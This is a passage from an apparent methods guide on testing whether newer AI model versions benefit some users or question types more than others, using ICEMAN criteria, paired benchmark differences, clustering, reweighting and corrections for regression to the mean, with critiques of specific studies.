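The user then rates the claim's overall credibility as very low (under 25% probability that the difference is real), low (25–50%), moderate (50–75%) or high (over 75%). The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), suggests that one "worst" answer should usually limit the rating to moderate, and two should limit it to low. Two answers in the next-worst category also limit it to moderate.

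The p-value counts no more than the other answers. In the manual's worked example, a drug for trauma patients reduced deaths from bleeding when doctors gave it within three hours of the injury, but seemed to increase them when given later. The interaction had a p-value below 0.0001, but the claim gets only a moderate rating, partly because there was little earlier evidence for it.

Before answering ICEMAN's questions, the user has to name one outcome, one scale and one characteristic, and check that the treatment could not have affected the characteristic. ICEMAN is only for claims that a difference exists, so it cannot support a claim that everyone gains equally. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. They also doubt that there will ever be enough data to check the ratings against later trials, because researchers rarely test a subgroup finding again.

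### AI against no AI, and newer against older

Many experiments on AI and skill compare people who have AI with people who don't. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. People with more education did better by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. This trial is stronger than most on ICEMAN's fourth question because the researchers designed it around this one gap.

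But the result does not show who would gain more from a better assistant. Suppose that, compared with having no AI, the old version raises success by 20 points for novices and 10 for experts, and the new version raises it by 22 and 16. Both versions help novices more than experts, but replacing the old version with the new one adds 2 points for novices and 6 for experts. Testing a claim about versions therefore requires a trial with at least two versions and an interaction test that compares them with each other.

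### 300 translators and 13 models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports such a trial, run in the summer of 2024, when the largest model available for it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three hundred professional translators each translated five short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, using one of 13 randomly assigned models or no AI. Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Among the texts translated with AI, a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) was associated with a 12.3% reduction in time.

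Each translator first did a baseline task without AI. Merali split the translators at the median time on this task and found that a tenfold increase in compute cut translation time by 4.9% for the faster half and 21.1% for the slower half (p = 0.017). This compares versions, because the regression includes only the 1,392 texts translated with AI. The baseline task came before the translators used any model, so the claim passes ICEMAN's preliminary check.

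The contrast between 4.9% and 21.1% depends heavily on the scale, however. Merali ran the regression in seconds, then divided both groups' savings by the same number, which matches the average time for all 1,500 texts. The regression coefficients also imply an approximate average time for each group, if each did half the texts:

| | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved per tenfold increase in compute | 21 | 90 |
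| As a share of everyone's average time (427 seconds) | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| Group's own average time with AI (seconds) | 230 | 595 |
| Saving as a share of the group's own time | 9% | 15% |

Slower workers have more seconds to save. If a tenfold increase in compute cut everyone's time by 12.3%, the slower half would save about 73 seconds and the faster half about 28. That 45-second difference would be about two thirds of the 69-second difference that Merali found. In seconds, the slower half saved more than four times as much as the faster half, but as a share of each group's own time, it saved less than twice as much. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, this difference of 6 percentage points is no more than about one standard error from zero.

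The right scale depends on the question. An employer who pays by the hour saves more money by giving the better model to slow workers, and seconds measure that directly. But the data do not show that slower workers speed up four times as much in proportion, although Merali's percentages suggest it. Repeating the test on the logarithm of time would show whether the proportional speedup differs by skill. Merali used the logarithm for the overall effect of compute, and found a reduction of about 9%, but reports the skill interaction only in seconds.

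### ICEMAN's questions applied to the translators

In the trial's registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), Merali listed the interaction between baseline ability and compute as a main outcome. The claim is therefore better supported than most subgroup claims in one respect, since the idea clearly came before the data. But the public part of the registration does not state a predicted direction or define ability, and the full analysis plan is not public. This counts as an unclear prediction, the second-worst answer to ICEMAN's first question.

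Merali cites earlier experiments on professional writing and legal work in which AI helped the least skilled people most. These experiments give the claim some support, but only indirectly, because they compared AI with no AI rather than larger models with smaller ones.

The p-value of 0.017 also gets the second-worst answer (0.01 to 0.05). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 to 127 seconds. The p-value is correct only if the standard errors are, and Merali does not mention clustering them by translator. If each translator had used the same model for all five texts, a correlation of 0.12 between texts by the same person would have been enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

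The translators probably changed models between texts, which would make clustering matter much less. The registration describes dividing people among the 14 conditions "in each follow-up task". The published counts fit this description: 300 translators with five texts each make 1,500, of which 108 were done without AI. That number would be a multiple of five if everyone had kept the same condition throughout. Random assignment for each text spreads a slow translator's texts across several models, so ordinary standard errors for the effect of compute are roughly right. Publishing clustered standard errors would remove the remaining doubt.

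The small number of models is harder to fix. Merali randomly assigned models, not compute, and models with more compute may also be newer or come from different companies. With only 13 models, one unusually good or bad model can change the slope of the fitted line. The trial can show that slower translators saved more seconds with some of these models than with others, but showing that compute caused this would require more models or a comparison of models that differ only in compute.

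The registration listed only two interactions, one with ability and one with language, so the trial does fairly well on the number of characteristics. But it also had more than one outcome to choose from. Merali calls earnings per minute, which include bonuses for quality, the preferred measure of productivity, yet reports the skill difference only for time. Merali also describes ranking translators by baseline earnings per minute, but splits them by baseline time. A slow but careful translator could count as highly skilled by earnings and unskilled by time.

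Splitting at the median is better than searching for the best cutpoint, but it discards information, and nothing public shows that Merali chose the median split in advance. A regression on baseline time itself would not have needed a cutpoint.

Three of the five answers are therefore in the second-worst category, and none is in the worst. A rating of low credibility seems fair, bordering on moderate for the claim measured in seconds. The claim that slower workers gain more in proportion to their own time deserves a lower rating, because the p-value on that scale would almost certainly be above 0.05.

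### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) reported a larger trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked with one of 13 models or no AI on tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or analysing an A/B test. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali classified them as "agentic" if they needed several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and as "non-agentic" if they mainly needed analysis or writing.

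The differences that Merali emphasises compare AI with no AI:

| Gain from having any AI | Non-agentic tasks | Agentic tasks | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 | 0.043 |
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.83 | $0.18 | 0.050 |
| Grade (points out of 7) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Time saved (seconds) | 171 | 105 | 0.78 |

The last p-value comes from dividing the published interaction by its standard error. These four results are not independent, because earnings with bonuses combine speed and quality. None would be significant under Holm's procedure, even in a family of just the first three. Merali points out that the participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools. The smaller gain on agentic tasks is therefore weak evidence about AI agents that can operate a spreadsheet themselves.

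Merali then estimates that each year of model progress, measured by release date, was associated with about an 8% reduction in task time. The reduction was 10.7% for non-agentic tasks (p < 0.05) and 4.8% for agentic tasks, which was not significant. Merali writes that the rate of improvement "differs significantly" between the two, but this claim relies only on one reduction being significant and the other not. The difference between them is 0.8 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.42). After Merali adjusts for participants' background, the reductions are 10.5% for non-agentic tasks and 9.6% for agentic tasks.

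For earnings with bonuses, the same calculation does give a significant difference between the trends, with p of about 0.03. However, the trends also include the people without AI, about a third of the sample, whom Merali coded as if they had a model released in November 2022. Since AI increased earnings much more on non-agentic tasks, placing these people at the start of the trend line makes the line for those tasks steeper, even if newer models are no better than older ones.

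The regressions on training compute avoid this problem because they include only people who had AI. A tenfold increase in compute went with a 5.4% reduction in time on non-agentic tasks and a 6.5% reduction on agentic ones. It raised earnings with bonuses by $0.22 per minute on both. So the difference between task types disappears when models are compared only with each other. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the gains are equal, and compute captures only part of what makes newer models better. A trend by release date among AI users alone would be a more direct test, but Merali doesn't report one.

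The appendix also gives the effect of compute on time for each profession:

| | People with AI in the analysis | Change in time per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 85 | +6% | −18% to +37% |
| Data analysts | 131 | −9% | −24% to +9% |
| Managers | 100 | −9% | −25% to +10% |

Models trained with more compute seem to slow consultants down and speed up the other two professions, but all three intervals include zero. An omnibus test for differences between the three published estimates gives Q = 1.1 with two degrees of freedom (p of about 0.58). The overall effect of compute has a p-value of 0.31, and a trial that can't clearly detect the overall effect has little chance of detecting differences between professions.

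### Was the skill finding tested again?

The second trial would have been well suited to testing whether less skilled workers gain more from better models. A registration from May 2025, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), appears to describe this trial. Merali planned to include 250 people in five professions and 16 models, give each person a baseline task, and test whether the effects on time, earnings and grade varied with ability.

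The published paper covers three professions and 13 models, and none of its 30 regression tables includes an interaction with ability. Merali does not describe a baseline task and may have dropped it, which would have made the planned test impossible. Merali may instead have run the test and not reported it, and readers cannot tell which happened. Either way, the second trial neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about translators. A sentence on what happened to the planned test would have made both papers easier to judge.

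### A skill group that the model may have changed

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, compared an older and a newer version of OpenAI's image generator. They randomly assigned people to recreate a target picture using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. The analysis covered 1,893 participants, who each made at least ten attempts. The researchers scored each attempt by its similarity to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. DALL-E 3 raised the average score by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

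The gain was smaller for people who performed better (p = 0.015). Jahani and colleagues say they divided people into ten groups by performance, but the coefficients match the average gain only if the groups are numbered up to about 100. If so, the gain falls from about 0.022 for the weakest performers to 0.011 for the strongest.

The paper describes no test of skill before the experiment, so the performance ranking seems to come from the pictures people made with their assigned model. This fails ICEMAN's preliminary check, because the model may have affected who counts as a strong performer, just as a friendlier version can affect who becomes a heavy user.

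If Jahani and colleagues ranked people separately within each arm, the comparison still shows that the worst results improved more than the best ones, so the spread narrowed. But the people who did worst with DALL-E 3 may not be the kind of people who would have done worst with DALL-E 2. Someone who writes long, precise prompts might do poorly with a model that ignores the details and very well with one that follows them. A short task on a third model before assignment would have given a proper measure of skill.

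The researchers also split the total gain into two parts by running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. About half the gain came from the better model and half from people writing better prompts for it. They conclude that the model's part mainly benefits weaker performers (p = 0.021), while the part due to prompting does not vary meaningfully with performance (p = 0.24). But the two interaction coefficients are almost identical (−0.000059 and −0.000056), and the p-values differ mainly because the second coefficient's standard error is nearly twice as large.

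### Trials on platforms and trials of persuasion

Companies can run much larger experiments on their own products. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two models that suggest wording for adverts. The newer model had extra training that rewarded text likely to attract clicks. Over ten weeks, it raised the click rate by 6.7% (p = 0.03), from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

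Jiang and colleagues recorded each advertiser's expertise, budget and industry, and whether it was new to the platform. They used these characteristics to adjust the overall estimate and reported no interaction tests in their main analysis. They suggest that such tools could make advertising easier for new and inexperienced businesses. That is plausible, but they would need an interaction test to show that those businesses gain more from the newer model.

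Even with 35,000 advertisers, this trial was too small for such a test to be informative, because click rates vary so much between advertisers. The overall effect is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. If half the advertisers were new, the standard error of the difference in effect between new and other advertisers would be at least twice as large, so the trial would have only about 19% power to detect a difference as big as the overall gain. For 80% power, the click rate would have to rise by about 18% more in one group than in the other.

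Some of the largest trials with many models study persuasion. In these trials, a "better" model changes more minds, which is not necessarily a gain for the user. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports an experiment on 25,982 Americans, in which those in the AI group read a message by one of 24 models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models, an average of about 4,000 per model. A comparison of two such models would include about 8,000 people, twice as many as in the language example but still too few to detect most plausible interactions.

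A persuasion experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to test several characteristics properly. The researchers registered their hypotheses, used a separate confirmatory sample of 1,523 people, accounted for several topics per person, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They tested six characteristics, including trust in language models and familiarity with them. They expected five of the six to make people more receptive or more resistant, but none of those five was significant after correction.

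But these tests measured which people AI persuades more easily, not which people respond differently to different models. The researchers compared model families only descriptively. For example, 57% of conversations with models from the company Z-AI ended with the person on the side the model had argued for (interval 53% to 62%), compared with an average of 53.7% for all models. To find out whether a newer model is especially persuasive to people who trust AI, the researchers would have to add the product of model and trust to the regression and recruit far more than 1,523 people.

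## When both versions answer the same questions

A trial shows how each user did with one version, but not how the same user would have done with the other. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, call this the fundamental difficulty of causal inference. This difficulty disappears when a developer tests both versions on a fixed set of questions, because each version can answer every question without being affected by the other's answers.

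Both versions answer identical questions, so the comparison doesn't need random assignment, which trials use to make their two arms alike on average. The developer only has to keep everything else the same, including the instructions, tools, time limit and grading.

The closest medical equivalent is a *crossover trial*, in which each patient takes both treatments, one after the other. According to *Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation in crossover trials balanced for period*, this design is efficient because measurements usually vary much more between patients than within one patient. But patients change over time, so researchers have to randomise the order of the treatments.

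The *paired difference* for a question is the new version's score minus the old version's. Its average over a slice is the slice's gain, and the interaction test compares these averages between slices.

### How much precision pairing adds

Suppose a slice has n questions, each version's scores have variance v, and the two versions' scores on the same question have a correlation of r. If the developer gave half the questions to each version, as in a trial, the gain would have this squared standard error:

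v/(n/2) + v/(n/2) = 4v/n

If both versions answer all n questions, the squared standard error is:

(v + v − 2rv)/n = 2v(1 − r)/n

Dividing the first result by the second gives 2/(1 − r). The squared standard error of an interaction is the sum of the two slices' squared standard errors, so the same factor applies to the interaction if r is similar in both slices.

| Correlation r | 2/(1 − r) | Unpaired questions that match 1,000 paired ones |
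|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10,000 |

Even if the two versions' scores are uncorrelated, pairing halves the squared standard error because each version answers twice as many questions. The rest of the reduction comes from cancelling out differences in question difficulty.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method, which is standard in other sciences, to tests of language models. One of the paper's worked examples understates the benefit of pairing. With r = 0.5, it gives the reduction in variance as a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of half.

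The correlation depends on how similar the versions are. Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues studied models before and after changes that make them cheaper to run. In a typical pair, each model gets about half the questions right and the two disagree on about 10% of them, which implies a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. A new release from the same model family probably falls somewhere between these cases.

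### One thousand questions per slice

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions in fluent English and 1,000 in non-native English, and both versions answer all of them once:

| | Fluent English | Non-native English |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 57% | 56% |
| Only the new version right | 9% | 6% |
| Only the old version right | 3% | 4% |
| Both versions wrong | 31% | 34% |
| Gain (points) | 6 | 2 |

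Each paired difference is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance is the share of questions on which the versions disagree, minus the square of the gain:

- fluent English: 0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06² = 0.1164
- non-native English: 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0996

The standard error of the difference in gain is √(0.1164/1,000 + 0.0996/1,000), or about 1.5 points. The difference of 4 points is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

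The success rates are the same as in the trial with 4,000 users, where the standard error was 3.1 points and the p-value was 0.19. If the developer had split these 2,000 questions between the versions, the standard error would have been 4.3 points. The paired design needs about 1,060 questions per slice for 80% power to detect a 4-point difference.

The correlation in this example is high, at 0.75 to 0.79. If it were 0.5 with the same success rates, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the p-value about 0.07.

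Many analysts compare two versions with *McNemar's test*, which uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues use an exact form of it. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of these questions, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution.

This test can be extended to slices by comparing the share of disagreements that the new version wins in each. It wins 90 of 120 in fluent English (75%) and 60 of 100 in non-native English (60%), and the difference has a p-value of about 0.02. But this comparison tests whether the odds ratios are equal (90/30 = 3 against 60/40 = 1.5), not whether the gains in percentage points are. If the new version won 18% of a slice's questions and lost 6%, instead of 9% and 3%, its share of wins would be the same but its gain would double.

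Kübler and colleagues also recommend saving money by dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. A developer who does this must still count the dropped questions in the denominator. Otherwise, in the extreme case where only the disagreements remain, the gains of 6 and 2 points would become 50 and 20.

### Many slices at once

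Developers often tag questions by topic, language, length and format, which produces many overlapping slices. They can apply the maximum-statistic method of Bornkamp and colleagues to these slices by replacing each question's pseudo-outcome with its paired difference and keeping the coin tosses and all other steps the same. This works because the average paired difference in any slice estimates that slice's gain, without a model to predict the outcomes.

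Paired differences are also much less noisy. In the language example, their standard deviation is about 33 points. If the developer had instead given each question to only one version, chosen at random, pseudo-outcomes that used only the slices' average success rates would have a standard deviation of about 97 points. The ratio of the two variances is nearly 9, which equals 2/(1 − r), as derived above.

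Sechidis and colleagues use a different method to estimate how extreme the largest statistic would be by chance. They shuffle the pseudo-outcomes among the patients, which breaks any link with the patients' characteristics. A developer could likewise shuffle the paired differences among the questions. But Sechidis and colleagues point out that shuffling tests whether the whole distribution, not only its average, is unrelated to the characteristics.

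Shuffling questions between slices can cause false alarms when the versions disagree more often in one slice than in another. Suppose neither of two slices has any gain, but the versions disagree on 30% of the questions in a slice of 100 and on 10% in a slice of 1,900. Shuffling spreads the disagreements evenly, so the small slice looks more precise than it is, and a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 23% of the time. The analyst can largely fix this by dividing the difference between the slices' gains by its standard error, recalculated from each slice's own data after every shuffle. The coin tosses avoid the problem because each question's difference stays in its own slice.

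Existing software covers most of these steps, but not the interaction test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that compares models on the same questions, handles clusters and corrects for multiple tests. It can run the comparison separately within each subset of questions, but it doesn't test whether the improvement differs between subsets. To test this, a user can calculate the paired differences in each of two subsets, then run the library's unpaired test on them as if they were scores from two models.

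*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox for checking whether one medical-imaging model performs differently across groups of patients. It uses a standardised permutation test with Holm's correction. It accepts any measure that is an average of values for single items, so a developer can enter each item's difference in score between the two versions and test whether the improvement differs between groups. Unusually, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over instead of with everyone else, which leaves out older women and younger men.

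### Questions that belong together

Questions about the same passage don't provide independent evidence, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors for them, as for users with many sessions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's average score was about three times the ordinary one.

For an interaction, the correlation that matters is between the paired differences, not the scores themselves. A difficult passage lowers both versions' scores, and this cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The differences are still correlated if the new version gains more on some passages than on others. Suppose each slice has 100 passages with ten questions each, and paired differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The squared standard error is then multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. In the language example, this raises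 the standard error from 1.5 to 2.5 points and the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.10.

Clusters that extend across slices have the opposite effect. MGSM contains the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. A developer comparing two of these languages can subtract one paired difference from the other for each problem, then average the results. In the language example, suppose the non-native slice contained reworded versions of the fluent slice's 1,000 questions. If the paired differences for the two wordings had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 points. More importantly, the slices would also have the same content.

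A *mixed model* is a regression in which each passage and each question has its own random effect. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted one to the scores of six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from ordinary paired differences. Leaving out the question effect therefore loses most of the benefit of pairing.

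But this statistical model lets subjects differ only in difficulty, not in how much one AI model gains over another. Difficulty cancels out of a paired difference, so the statistical model does not account for gains that vary between passages, as they did in the example above. To account for them, the analyst has to add a random effect for the gain in each cluster or use Miller's clustered formula on the paired differences.

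### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The paired differences therefore vary for two reasons. The new version's true gain differs from question to question, and each run adds its own noise. If each version answers every question K times, the squared standard error of a slice's gain is:

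(question variance + run variance / K) / n

Wang found that the runs usually add more noise than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from the runs.

Suppose run noise makes up two thirds of the variance in the language example. The table compares the effect of repeated runs with the effect of spending the same money on new questions that both versions answer once.

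| Runs per question | Standard error of the interaction (points) | With new questions instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

New questions are better than repeated runs because they reduce both parts of the variance. Repeated runs are useful when questions are scarce, as they often are in slices that represent small groups of users. The analyst should first average the runs for each question. Treating five runs of 1,000 questions as 5,000 questions would give a standard error of 0.66 points instead of the correct 1.00.

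Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the system under test and may only turn run noise into question noise, which averaging cannot remove. Kübler and colleagues note that even at a temperature of zero, rounding can make answers change with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch. A simple check is to run the old version twice and test it against itself in every slice. If the gains seem to differ between slices, something is wrong with the set-up or the analysis.

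### Slices with different content

All this makes the estimate for each slice precise, but it doesn't make the slices comparable with each other or with groups of people. If a trial finds that native speakers gain more because they bring more coding tasks, that reflects a real difference in how native speakers use the AI. But if a test set contains more coding questions in fluent English than in non-native English, that may only reflect how someone collected the questions.

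Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied a similar problem in models that predict outcomes such as illness. They showed that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when the groups' data differ. To test whether a particular characteristic explains the difference, they reweighted the whole data set to match one group's mix of that characteristic, then compared the model's performance on the reweighted data with its actual performance on that group.

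The method also works on paired differences. Suppose coding questions make up 60% of the fluent slice and 20% of the non-native slice, and the new version gains 10 points on coding and nothing on other questions. The fluent slice then gains 6 points and the non-native slice gains 2. If the slices are the same size, coding questions make up 40% of the combined set. To match the non-native slice's mix of questions, the developer gives each coding question a weight of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and every other question a weight of 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. The reweighted gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, the same as in the non-native slice, so the difference in content explains the whole interaction.

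A developer who wants to know which users gain more needs to reweight each group's slice to match what that group really asks. If coding makes up 40% of non-native speakers' real requests, their gain is 4 points, not 2.

Reweighting also requires overlap between the slices. If one slice contains almost no coding questions, the few it has get very large weights. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled comparison can hide a model's faults. Suppose non-native speakers ask more about immigration forms, and the new version handles these badly because its developer neglected them. Controlling for topic would remove the difference between the slices, but the new version would still serve non-native speakers worse.

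### Questions and simulated users in place of people

Even when the topics match, the test may not resemble what the people in a group would do. Many tests of AI agents use another language model to play the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, checked this practice on customer-service tasks such as returning an order. They changed only the model that played the user, and the same agent's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. That 9-point range is larger than most gains a developer would want to compare.

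They then had people from four countries do 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's success rate with simulated users and measured how much its success rate with real people differed. The average gap was 11.7 points for the first dialect and 20.3 for the second.

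As with the rank shifts in HUMAINE, chance contributes to both figures. With roughly 70 to 80 attempts at each of six difficulty levels, chance alone would produce an average gap of 4 or 5 points. But it affects both dialects about equally, so it doesn't explain why one gap is so much larger.

The simulated users in this study did not imitate either dialect, so the result does not show how well a simulation of one group would work. The study also involved only one version of the agent. If a simulation misjudged both versions by the same amount, the error would cancel out of the paired difference. But the errors may differ, because a new version may be better specifically at the polite, orderly conversation that simulated users produce.

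Real systems also adapt to their users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers when the researchers asked for company recommendations without any user history, but in 35% of the answers from participants' accounts. Sending a slice of questions to a system with no memory of the user can't show a gain from better use of memory.

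Test questions that have leaked into a model's training data can also bias its results, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. If the new version's training data include more of the fluent questions than of the non-native ones, the fluent slice will show a larger gain that users will not experience.

### Graders that make different mistakes in different slices

Suppose a grader accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If these rates are the same for both versions, then:

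measured gain = (s − f) × true gain

The grader might accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones in fluent English, but 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones in non-native English. If the true gain is 6 points in both slices, the measured gains are (0.95 − 0.05) × 6 = 5.4 points and (0.85 − 0.25) × 6 = 3.6 points. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely from the grader's errors.

The problem is worse if the grader treats the versions differently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that language models used as graders often favour answers in their own style or from their own model family. Suppose both versions get 40% of the essay questions wrong, and the grader accepts 5% of the old version's wrong answers and 10% of the new version's. The new version then appears to gain 2 points on essays but nothing on multiple-choice questions, where style doesn't matter.

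More questions won't remove either error. The developer needs people to grade a random sample of each version's answers in each slice, without being told which version produced each answer. The developer can then use the grades to estimate s and f and correct the gains. The standard error also has to include the uncertainty in these estimates.

### Slicing by the old version's score

Developers want to know whether a new version helps most with hard questions. Defining hard questions as those the old version got wrong produces an interaction even when the two versions are identical.

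Suppose every question has its own success rate, the same for both versions, and these rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each version answers every question once. Among the questions the old version got wrong, the average success rate is 33%, so the new version appears to gain 33 points. Among those the old version got right, the average is 67%, so the new version appears to lose 33 points. These apparent changes are *regression to the mean*. The old version got some of the questions in the "hard" slice wrong through bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the new version.

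Medical researchers know this problem well. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes blood-pressure trials in which drugs seemed to work best in patients with very high pressure, a pattern that disappeared under a suitable analysis. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* explains that the bias is negative because the baseline is subtracted to calculate the change, so anything that raises the baseline by chance also lowers the change. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* notes that the correlation between baseline and change is −0.71 for two unrelated scores with equal variance.

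Using one set of the old version's runs to form the slices and a separate set to calculate the gain removes the part of the problem that comes from luck. In the example, fresh runs of the old version would also succeed on 33% of the "hard" questions, so the gain would be zero.

But separate runs are not enough if the versions reliably get different questions right. Suppose each version always gives the same answer and gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 450 of them in common. The new version gets 150 of the old version's 400 failures right, a gain of 37.5 percentage points, and misses 150 of its 600 successes, a loss of 25 points. These changes are real, but they don't show that the new version is better at hard questions, because the old version also gets 37.5% of the new version's failures right.

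A slice of the old version's known failures, such as a collection of user complaints, has this bias built in. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found the same problem in test sets that researchers had filtered to be hard for a particular model. Such sets can overstate the difficulty for that model. Regression to the mean probably also affects the results of *Lost in Simulation*, where Seshadri and colleagues classed tasks as the hardest if the agent had failed all five simulated attempts. Real people in the United States then succeeded on 31% of attempts at those tasks, but new simulated attempts would probably have had some successes too.

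A better measure of difficulty comes from outside the comparison, such as human ratings or an unrelated model's scores. Another check, Oldham's method, correlates the gain with the average of the two versions' scores. In both examples above, it would show no relationship.

### Two thousand questions and two new versions

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) provides a good test of these ideas. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models. Each model answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The questions were split equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli used the *Reliable Change Index*, a method from clinical psychology, to decide whether each question's score had changed by more than the noise between runs. In practice, the score had to change by at least two answers out of ten.

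| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gain (points) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Questions that improved | 220 or 321 | 306 |
| Questions that got worse | 206 or 270 | 254 |
| 95% limit from shuffling the versions | 229 | 299 |

The paper's counts of changed questions for Llama are inconsistent. The percentages for all 2,000 questions imply counts of 220 and 206, but the counts given for a subset of 952 questions are 321 and 270. A subset cannot contain more changed questions than the full set, so at least one pair of counts is wrong.

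Cacioli concludes that the new versions' overall gains are small because large improvements and losses on different questions nearly cancel out. The shuffling is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The published limits are almost exactly what you would get by tossing a coin for each changed question to decide whether it improved or got worse. For Llama's 426 changed questions (220 + 206), this gives an average of 213 and a 95% limit of about 230. For Qwen's 560, it gives an average of 280 and a limit of about 299. If Cacioli shuffled this way, the test shows only whether improvements outnumber losses, not whether the changes exceed the noise. Improvements do outnumber losses for Qwen. For Llama, they don't clearly outnumber losses on the smaller counts, and the larger counts don't match the published limit.

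The threshold for a "reliable" change is also too low for questions of medium difficulty. If a model's true success rate on a question is 50% both before and after, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% would require a difference of at least five.

The main conclusion still holds because many of the changes are far larger. About 300 questions for Llama and 470 for Qwen shifted by at least four answers out of ten. Chance would produce a shift that large on at most 12% of questions with no real change. Cacioli removed the questions that could not show a change, which left 952 for Llama and 652 for Qwen, so chance would explain at most about 110 and 80 of these shifts.

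Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, while each improved in the other three subjects. In each family, the outcomes differed between subjects (p < 0.001). However, that test compares the shares of questions that improved, got worse or stayed the same, so it could be significant because one subject had more changes in both directions, even if all four had the same net gain.

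We can check this roughly by assuming that each subject had about a quarter of the changed questions. For Qwen, law would then have about 62 improvements and 78 losses, which could easily be chance (p about 0.19). But improvements make up a smaller share of the changes in law than in the other subjects (p about 0.005, or 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for four subjects). For Llama, using the smaller counts, the loss in physics has a p of about 0.03, or 0.14 after correction, and the comparison with the other subjects has a corrected p of about 0.015. So both new versions probably did less well in one subject than in the rest, but the evidence that Llama got worse in physics is weak, and the evidence that Qwen got worse in law is weaker. Cacioli has published the data, so anyone can replace this check with a test of the average paired differences.

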